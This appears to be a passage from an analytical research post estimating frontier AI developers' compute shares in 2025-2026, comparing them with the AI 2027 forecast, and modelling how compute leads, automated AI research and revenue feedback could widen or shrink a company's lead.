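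H100e also isn't a perfect measure of what chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power, the basis of Epoch AI's H100e, grew only 2.6-fold. A developer that gets the newest chips first can therefore probably run more agents than its share of H100e suggests.

### Who used the most in late 2026

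Epoch AI had no formal figures for the end of 2026 when it launched its estimates that September, so the evidence for late 2026 is indirect.

Spending suggests that OpenAI still had more computing power than Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that spending rose smoothly over the year, OpenAI spent about $14 billion in the third quarter, 1.4 times as much as Anthropic. In 2025, it spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic.

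Estimating computing power from spending became less reliable in 2026, because developers in a hurry paid very different prices. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, probably equal to about 280,000 H100e. That comes to $4.50 an hour for each H100e. At that price, $40 billion a year would rent 1 million H100e, compared with 2.7 million at OpenAI's implied 2025 price of $1.70.

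Anthropic bought a lot of compute at short notice, so it probably paid high prices for some of it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that such purchases turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a loss in the third. (The profit of nearly $2 billion that Bloomberg gave for the third quarter is an adjusted figure.)

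Forecasts of power capacity don't settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic will have more computing power. In its memo, OpenAI forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026. Parekh, drawing on The Information, gives 5 GW. Some outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites put both companies at 5 to 6 GW, which would make them about equal.

SpaceX probably fell further behind in the computing power it uses itself. Its two data centers had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, which left about 1.1 million for its own use after Anthropic's first rental. It then agreed to rent chips to Google, and in October it expanded its contract with Anthropic.

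DeepMind's computing power is the most uncertain. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than DeepMind was using in total at the end of 2025. Some of those chips were for Anthropic and other customers. But if DeepMind received 46% of them, its share of Google's running chips in 2025, it gained about 900,000 H100e from that quarter's shipments. OpenAI probably used more compute than Anthropic in late 2026, but nobody outside Google can say whether OpenAI used more than DeepMind.

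### Measured shares and AI 2027's path

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 gives the leader's share for each period in which it trains a new model. The last column shows that share multiplied by Dean's world total.

| Period | Leader's share | World total, H100e | Leader's compute, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 10 million | 0.6 million |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 18 million | 1.6 million |
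| April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 38 million | 5.3 million |
| March to August 2027 | 16% | 60 million | 9.6 million |
| August to December 2027 | 18% | 80 million | 14.4 million |

OpenAI had 8.7% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025, almost exactly the 9% forecast on this path. Measured against Dean's world total, its share was 10% to 15%, which would put it ahead of the path. That comparison is less close because Dean's total counts all the chips manufacturers have produced, with no allowance for installation.

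The two sources also define an H100e differently. Dean uses total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds. This makes little difference for Nvidia's main chips, since a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e for Dean and 2.53 for Epoch AI. Dean also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of the H100's performance and assumes that chips last roughly four years. Because of these differences, a gap of one or two percentage points between the sources is not meaningful.

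Estimates of the leader's share can be similar even when the chip counts behind them differ. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 of the world's 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or 5.4%. Epoch AI later estimated 384,000 of about 6.7 million, or 5.8%.

The comparison for 2026 requires some extrapolation. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold during the year, which would have brought it to about 4.9 million H100e by the end of September, the middle of Dean's third period. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate that Li found, it reached about 41 million H100e by then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, finds a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year, for the computing power of newly sold chips. OpenAI's share of the stock would be about 12%, a little below the 14% in AI 2027. Counting only running chips would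 raise it to about 15%. The AI Futures Project judged that compute growth in 2025 was mostly on pace with the scenario, with the possible exception of the largest single training run.

The bigger difference from AI 2027 may be in the five developers' combined share of compute. On Epoch AI's figures, their share of all chips sold rose from 22% at the end of 2024 to 31% a year later. Dean expects 65% at the end of 2027, which would require the share to more than double in two years. OpenAI's portion of the five developers' compute rose only from 26% to 28%, while Dean expects the leader to have 31% at the end of 2027. Dean's leader then has 1.25 times as much compute as its closest rival, Google's AGI effort. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had a measured 1.1 times as much as DeepMind, and it may not have led at all.

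## What extra computing power buys in capability

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in late November 2026 Parekh found that their best public models were level on Epoch AI's capability index. Extra compute doesn't turn directly into a better model because developers also need compute to serve customers and run experiments, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability.

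### One model takes a small part of the budget

In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He concluded that algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more compute) had dominated recent gains in capability, but he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if a developer uses far more compute to look for better methods than to train the model it releases.

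A rough calculation suggests that this happens. Under the assumptions in Dean's forecast, one H100e does about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 93 million chip-hours. The 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025 could do that in a little over three days. At $1.70 per chip-hour, the price implied by OpenAI's 2025 spending, the run would cost about $160 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. At $4.50 per chip-hour, it would cost less than 5% of that bill.

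AI 2027 assumes much larger training runs. Dean has the leading company use 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train Agent-1, which finishes training in February 2026. That is more than forty times the number of operations used to train most of the 2026 Claude models.

Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more than 10²⁶. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* cites an outside guess of about 10²⁷ for Mythos, which would be a quarter of Agent-1's total.

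Kaplan's data also show how much capability a developer can add after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A company that put all its extra compute into pretraining could therefore end up with the weaker product.

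### What a compute advantage is worth in months

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability a year later. Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

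Suppose a rival has half the leader's training compute and exactly the same methods. Its effective compute matches the leader's current level once its methods have become twice as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year and the leader has *R* times as much compute, the delay in months is:

12 × ln *R* / ln *g*

With *R* = 2 and *g* = 6, the rival is 4.6 months behind. Because the leader keeps improving too, the rival stays that far behind for as long as the ratio stays at 2.

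| Leader's compute compared with rival's | Efficiency grows 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.0 month | 0.6 months | 0.5 months |
| 1.5 times | 4.4 months | 2.7 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 15.1 months | 9.3 months | 7.2 months |

The columns differ so much because the rate of algorithmic progress is poorly known. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Growth in compute shortens the delay further. If both companies also triple their training compute every year, effective compute grows 18-fold a year, and a rival with half as much is only about three months behind.

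All this assumes that every company has the same methods. If the leader keeps its methods secret, a company with half the compute and methods six months out of date is nearly eleven months behind, because the two delays add up. The gap can also keep growing. If the leader's efficiency improves sixfold a year and the rival's only fourfold, a twofold advantage in effective compute becomes threefold after one year and 4.5-fold after two. But secrecy can also help a company with less compute, since methods about five months ahead of everyone else's would make up for having half as much compute as the leader.

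Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with less compute to compete. It can invent better methods faster, copy the leader's innovations, or use the leader's models, for example by training on text they generate. Only inventing better methods faster gives it a chance to overtake the leader. Copying helps only if it improves the smaller lab's efficiency more than the leader's, because an innovation that doubles both labs' efficiency leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged.

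### The lead projected and the lead observed

If efficiency grows sixfold a year and compute stays fixed, OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months is equivalent to having 1.6 to 3.8 times as much effective compute. The AI Futures Project's later estimate of zero to two months for the top American companies is equivalent to at most about 1.35 times as much.

Results for public models in November 2026 fit the later estimate. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was first on the day of its release in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, a different ranking from the one Parekh used. If the leader depends on the index, the lead is probably no more than a couple of months.

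But public models may not show who is ahead. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the newest scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its own loss curve, which ended with an unreleased November model. The two curves don't show who is ahead either, because the companies measure loss on different text. So either company could have a few months' lead that outsiders can't see.

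### How automated research would multiply a lead

The main argument in AI 2027 is that even a small lead becomes decisive once AI does the research. Dean expects the leader's research to run 4 times as fast as it would without AI in the first quarter of 2027, then 10, 50 and 2,000 times as fast. For a rival that follows exactly the same path a little later, the table converts the delay into the time the missing progress would have taken without AI.

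| Quarter of 2027 | Research speed | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 1 month behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Second | 10x | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Third | 50x | 12.5 years | 4 years |
| Fourth | 2,000x | 500 years | 170 years |

The rival is never more than three months behind, but the difference in capability grows because the leader gets more done in those three months. The bottom row shouldn't be taken literally, and Dean himself expects efficiency to be nearing the limits of intelligence by then, which would let a rival catch up. Still, the table shows why a lead of one month could matter as much in late 2027 as a lead of several years does now. The lead in months would also grow only if the leader sped up more than its rival does at the same stage, for instance because it had more chips.

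The argument depends on several premises:

- AI can do much of the work of AI research.
- Each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.
- The leader keeps most of the benefit from its rivals.
- Research doesn't stall for lack of compute to run experiments.

The best evidence on how much of the work AI can do comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the underlying estimate as 1.9 times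 the earlier pace on AECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it is unclear how well the finding carries over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the result hard to check, but they suggest that Anthropic thinks it has methods its rivals lack.

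A doubling is much more than earlier estimates implied. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labor and labor only part of what research needs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the same steps in the other direction. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

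Better methods and more training compute both contribute to progress. If methods used to supply between half and two thirds of it, doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Discovering methods takes labor and experiments. If those matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't change, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in methods. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times for methods, which gives 4 to 9 times for labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the current figure for labor is about 10. Anthropic's staff report about 12, which gives the calculation some support, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

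In the scenario, OpenBrain's speedup rises from 1.5 times in early 2026 to about 4 times a year later, so a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times by October 2026 is on or ahead of that path. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that speedup to be several months ahead of the scenario.

### Has the acceleration put Anthropic ahead?

If Anthropic had moved twice as fast for a year while OpenAI kept its old pace, Anthropic would have gained a year of ordinary progress on OpenAI. Its public models are nowhere near that far ahead. OpenAI may have sped up by a similar amount, Anthropic may have started from behind, or its lead may be in models it hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that the general acceleration is clear only when METR includes Anthropic's internal models.

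METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, so that some of the apparent acceleration was scores catching up with actual capability, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, the headline figure is weaker evidence of a growing lead than it appears.

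Rivals can also get some of the speedup by buying access to the leading company's models. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models helped outside engineers more than OpenAI's internal models helped OpenAI's own engineers, and that many people at Google DeepMind used Anthropic's models as part of a compute deal. A developer that sells its best research tool gives its competitors the same speedup a few weeks or months later. OpenBrain avoids this by holding back Agent-2 and Agent-3, but gives up sales by doing so.

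### When experiments run short of chips

An AI system can propose ideas and write code almost without limit, but a lab still needs chips to test the ideas. If a lab can run 100 experiments a month and its researchers already have 120 ideas, raising that number to 1,200 doesn't help unless the lab gets better at choosing which 100 to test. This is why OpenBrain shifts so many of its chips to experiments in 2027.

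Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labor ten times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress is about 3.5 times as fast. Making it 50 times as fast, as in Dean's third quarter, would take more than 1,200 times as much labor. If research compute also rises tenfold, progress is ten times as fast. A lab whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably did so, and that METR's 80% includes the effect of those chips. If labor and compute grew in proportion, AI accounts for 55% of that 80%, or 44% of the acceleration, and research compute accounts for 36% of the acceleration.

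According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. That doesn't rule out growth in compute for experiments. Anthropic's total compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, so it had chips to give its researchers. Tadepalli's exact split depends on how fully Anthropic adjusted, which nobody outside the company can measure yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how compute is allocated, and a few years of such figures would help a lot.

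The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If AI doubles the share of tested ideas that work, the lab learns twice as much from the same chips. With more efficient methods, many tests also need less computing power. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. METR's finding also isn't evidence that research can speed up without more chips, because Anthropic keeps adding them.

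Some improvements may also work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. If much of past progress was of this kind, some of the apparent improvement in software actually came from more compute, and progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

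Davidson's test for whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips is a ratio:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Each round of improvement speeds up the next if *r* is above about 1, and progress slows down if it is lower. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model. The new methods then look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tests them at the 2025 scale, it might find that the old methods would have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. With these made-up numbers, *r* falls by about a quarter, so a company that thought its *r* was 1.2 would really have an *r* of 0.9.

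Davidson thinks the actual correction is small, because developers probably measure their progress every few months, and their training compute grows much less in that time than in a year. He asks companies to publish data that would test this. Until they do, the premise that AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips is plausible but untested.

If experiments limit progress, a developer's lead depends heavily on its research compute. OpenAI had perhaps 9% more of this than Anthropic at the end of 2025. With the exponents in Greenblatt's formula and equally good researchers, OpenAI's software would improve only about 4% faster. Full automation would raise that to about 9%, because AI researchers also run on chips, so more compute would increase both labor and experiments. Doubling research compute gives 1.4 times the progress when people do the work and 2 times when AI does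 it all.

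## Whether a spending lead grows or shrinks

Extra compute speeds up research, but a lead in compute grows only if the faster progress brings in enough money to buy proportionally more compute next time. A model of two companies, using invented numbers, illustrates when this happens.

### A loop with two companies

Let *x* be the leader's compute divided by the rival's, so *x* = 1.5 means that the leader has 50% more. One turn of the compute feedback loop has three steps:

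1. The leader's capability is *x*^*a* times the rival's.
2. The revenue ratio is the capability ratio raised to the power *b*.
3. The next compute ratio, which depends on revenue and new capital, is the revenue ratio raised to the power *c*.

Together, the steps give

new *x* = *x*^*e*, where *e* = *a* × *b* × *c*

Each exponent measures how sensitive one quantity is to the one before it. For example, a company with twice its rival's revenue gets twice as much compute as its rival if *c* is 1, and 1.4 times as much if *c* is 0.5. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0.7, a 1.5-fold lead in compute becomes a 1.22-fold lead in capability, a 1.5-fold lead in revenue and a 1.33-fold lead in the next round of compute.

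| | Start | After one turn | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1.3 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.98 | 2.44 |
| *e* = 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| *e* = 0.7 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.15 |

Both companies could be growing several-fold a year in every row, because *x* compares them only with each other.

Small leads grow slowly. With *e* = 1.3, a lead of 1.5 takes about five turns to reach 4, and a lead of 1.1 takes about ten. One turn could easily take a year, because a developer has to sell its model, sign contracts and wait for chips. In AI 2027, OpenBrain avoids this delay by using its best model for research before selling it.

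### What raises or lowers each sensitivity

Automated research is the most important force that could raise *a*. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, it is 0.45 when people do the research and 1 when AI does it all. Suppose *b* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.9. Then *e* is 0.61 with human researchers and 1.35 with automated ones, and after three turns a lead of 1.5 has become 1.1 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. (This treats the progress made during one turn as the measure of capability, which is a simplification.)

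Imitation and hiring from competitors both lower *a*. 郑 (2026) reports in *AI周报|Anthropic第三季度由盈转亏；AMD预计明年营收增长超80%* that Claude Code's head of product announced a move to OpenAI on November 4, 2026, and that OpenAI said the same day it would buy a startup that hosts code for AI agents.

When customers can switch easily, *b* is higher because a slightly better model can win a lot of business, but the leader can also lose revenue more easily. Lock-in protects existing sales but lowers *b*, since buyers respond less to quality.

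Price competition also lowers *b*. Parekh notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models have the same list price, so neither earns a premium for being ahead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the lower prices cut its growth by about a tenth.

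The last sensitivity, *c*, is low when a company with less revenue can still buy as much compute. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Its operating costs were therefore about $21 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17.5 billion. OpenAI spent 1.2 times as much as Anthropic with 0.6 times the revenue, and investors' money covered the shortfall.

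Investors don't always reward heavy spending on compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after it spent heavily, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. Still, Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's buildout that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute. If chips and power are the limit instead, extra revenue adds less to a company's lead.

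A company that expands in a hurry also gets less computing power for its money. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58%, or $9.9 billion, in the third, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Of that, $5 billion went to short-term capacity, which cost much more than the company's long-term contracts. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, Anthropic got what $7.4 billion would have bought at long-term prices.

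### Luck and strategy

As long as the sensitivities are positive, the rival in this model can never overtake. A lead of 1.5 may shrink toward 1, but it never falls below it. Real developers do overtake each other, so the model needs another factor:

new *x* = *k* × *x*^*e*

Here *k* covers everything that compute doesn't explain, such as a good choice of product, a lucky research result or the loss of key staff. It is above 1 if these favor the leader and below 1 if they favor the rival.

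Suppose the loop amplifies leads, with *e* = 1.3, but better management gives the rival an advantage of a factor of 1.2 each turn. The leader starts with 1.5 times the rival's compute, and this ratio falls to 1.41, 1.30, 1.18, 1.03 and then 0.87, so the rival is ahead after five turns. The leader would have needed to start with 1.84 times the rival's compute to keep its lead.

A company with a steady advantage, such as good management, can keep a lead even in a loop that shrinks leads. With *e* = 0.7 and a steady advantage of 1.2, *x* settles at 1.84 instead of 1. For a while, the effect of good management can therefore look much like that of a runaway loop.

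Even with *k*, the model is simplified. It has only two companies, and neither has a rich parent company. It treats all the compute in each round as newly bought, but developers keep old chips for years, which slows any change in the ratio. It also assumes that both companies want to buy as much compute as they can.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as a test

OpenAI had far more money for compute than Anthropic in 2024 and 2025. The first two rows below come from Epoch AI. OpenAI's compute spending in the third row is the rough estimate given earlier.

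| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion | 2.7 |
| Cloud compute, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Compute, third quarter of 2026 | about $14 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.4 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | 0.6 |

By mid-2026 Anthropic had higher run-rate revenue than OpenAI. Epoch AI had found that after each company passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year and OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold. If those trends continued, Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026, though its growth had already slowed to about sevenfold a year.

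If a feedback loop amplified compute leads and depended on nothing else, OpenAI would have stayed ahead. So either the loop was weak or some other factor favored Anthropic, and several factors could have done so.

The first is product focus. Landymore writes that Anthropic cornered the corporate market with its coding tools while OpenAI concentrated on consumers. When coding agents became good enough to sell in large numbers, Anthropic was already focused on that market. This was partly strategy and partly luck, since nobody knew in advance which kind of product would succeed first.

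The two companies also used their compute differently. ChatGPT has a huge number of free users, and in August 2026 its advertising was on track to bring in only about $1 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, while OpenAI took in about $0.70. Anthropic's figure would still be about $1.60 if its revenue excluded its cloud partners' cut.

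The spending figures also overstate OpenAI's lead in computing power. The two companies probably had almost the same amount of research compute at the end of 2025, so on that measure OpenAI hardly had a lead for the loop to amplify.

These explanations are all plausible, and they overlap. For example, Anthropic may have earned more per dollar of compute because it focused on coding. Nobody can separate the explanations by comparing only two companies.

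The numbers don't determine *e* either. If *k* is 1, the fall in the compute spending ratio from 2.7 to 2.4 implies *e* = 0.87, and the fall from 2.4 to 1.4 implies 0.38. If *k* can be any constant, the model fits all three ratios exactly, but only with *e* = 4.3 and a roughly 30-fold advantage for Anthropic per turn, which is absurd.

The table adds three comparisons between OpenAI and its other rivals. The ratios use Epoch AI's central compute estimates, and the last column is again calculated with *k* = 1 and a turn of one year.

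| OpenAI's compute compared with | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Implied *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.84 | 1.46 | 0.6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.55 | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 1.89 | 2.83 | 1.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 1.10 | the lead changed hands |

OpenAI's lead seems to have shrunk over one rival and grown over two others in the same year. Even that is uncertain, because Epoch AI's spending method puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 about 30% higher, which lowers the figure for Meta to 0.8. Meta and Google also fund AI research from other businesses, so their compute is weak evidence about a loop that runs on AI revenue.

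The next year or so should be a better test of *c*, because the company with more revenue now has less compute. At You's growth rates of fourfold a year for Anthropic's compute spending and threefold for OpenAI's, OpenAI's spending would fall from 1.4 times Anthropic's to the same level in 14 months, by the autumn of 2027. If OpenAI still spends more by then on much less revenue, revenue matters less than assumed in the loop.

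Anthropic's revenue lead hasn't grown steadily. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, about the same as OpenAI's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Anthropic's lead then widened in October.

### When the leaders run out of other people's chips

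The two companies can both gain compute from the rest of the world for a while. Epoch AI works through a case in which they jointly have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. After *t* years their share is

20% × (4/3)^*t*

It doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five. The table also shows the share of each year's new chips that the pair would have to buy if nobody retires old chips.

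| Year | Share at the start | Part of the new chips needed | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 84% |

In the sixth year they would need 126% of the new chips, which is possible only if they take over chips that other companies already use. In practice they would hit the limit sooner, because Google and Meta won't willingly give up their orders.

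The timing depends heavily on how fast the two companies' compute and the world's compute grow. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's most recent measurement, and the companies' compute quadruples each year, their share reaches 73% after three years, and they can't keep quadrupling after that. But OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 implies slower growth. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example, which would mean OpenAI's power grows 2.5-fold a year. If chips keep improving as before, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If both companies grew at that rate and the world's total still tripled each year, their share would take more than six years to double.

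A company that already has a large share reaches this ceiling first. Suppose the world's compute triples from 100 units to 300, and a developer buys half of the new chips, gaining 100 units. Its compute grows 11-fold if it started with 10 units, but only 3.5-fold if it started with 40. The leader can't keep multiplying its compute by buying a larger share of world production, because there isn't much left to buy. Its orders also push up the price. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of a 30% rise in the hourly price of AI chips in early 2026.

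Once the top developers reach the ceiling, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does. Epoch AI estimates that this would require capex to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Aschenbrenner forecast about that much, but Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Slower compute growth wouldn't stop progress, since companies can keep training new models on the chips they have.

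This arithmetic doesn't show which of the two companies is ahead. If they held 80% of the world's compute between them, they could have 40% each, a ratio of 1, or 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3. But as their combined share nears the ceiling, a chip that one company buys is more likely to be one the other wanted. Competition between them could then become fiercer, and a company might reserve capacity partly to keep it from its rival.

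High concentration doesn't prove that a company has market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration may only reflect efficient companies winning customers. Whether a company has market power also depends on how the market is defined. A company could dominate coding agents and still have a modest share of the global AI market.

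### What economic theory predicts

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the market more cheaply than two. They attributed this to economies of scale, which their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, also describes.

A market like this can still support two sellers if it is big enough:

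number of developers that can break even = the market's gross profit ÷ the research cost of each

Sales of $200 billion at a 44% gross margin yield $88 billion of gross profit. If each developer needs $30 billion a year for research, that profit can support two developers but falls $2 billion short of supporting a third. If each needs $50 billion, it can support only one.

But developers choose how much to spend on research, and they tend to spend more as sales grow. The economist John Sutton showed that in industries where companies compete by spending on quality, a larger market doesn't necessarily support many more companies. If sales and research costs both double, the number of surviving companies in the example stays the same. This is a good reason to expect a few frontier developers, though not to expect only one. *AI and the Economy* (2026) also describes opposing forces, with AI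 lowering barriers to entry while economies of scale and first-mover advantages strengthen the largest companies.

In a standard model of a winner-take-all contest, the leader spends *A*, the rival spends *B*, and the leader's chance of winning is *A* / (*A* + *B*). If the prize is worth $400 billion to both, each spends $100 billion. If the prize grows equally for both, they spend more but still spend equal amounts. They spend different amounts if they value the prize differently or pay different rates for capital. For example, if the prize is worth $600 billion to the leader and $300 billion to the rival, the leader spends twice as much.

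A head start can even lead a company to cut its spending instead of extending its lead. If its earlier work is worth $30 billion of new spending, the leader spends $70 billion while the rival still spends $100 billion, and their chances of winning are equal. This result assumes that the two companies choose their budgets once, at the same time.

In a race with several stages, a slightly larger lead can end the competition, because a follower that falls too far behind may give up. Suppose catching up costs $150 billion and the winner gets $1 trillion. A rival with a 20% chance of winning has an expected payoff of $200 billion, so it keeps going. If its chance falls to 10%, its expected payoff is only $100 billion and it should quit. The leader then doesn't need to spend as much.

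That outcome requires that the loser get little or nothing, that the follower know how far behind it is, and that it have no quick way to jump ahead. Frontier AI in 2026 met none of these conditions well. If second place in the example were worth $400 billion, a rival with a 10% chance of winning would expect $460 billion and stay in. OpenAI ranked second in revenue and still had annualized revenue of $50 billion. Developers often kept their best models unreleased, so rivals couldn't see the true gap, and Anthropic had shown that a follower could overtake within months.

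### How one company could still break away

To pull far ahead of its rivals, a company needs either several rounds of the loop with *e* well above 1 or one large increase in its share of compute. The first three developments below could raise *e*, and the last two could cause such an increase.

- **One developer automates research and keeps the benefit.** It would have to hold back both its methods and its best research model, and be well ahead of its rivals in automation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month, so Anthropic isn't the only company speeding up.
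- **The second-best model becomes nearly worthless.** This could happen in work where a small difference in quality decides the result, such as finding a security flaw before an attacker does. The leader could then charge much more than its rival, as long as it sold the model and the rival couldn't match it within a few months.
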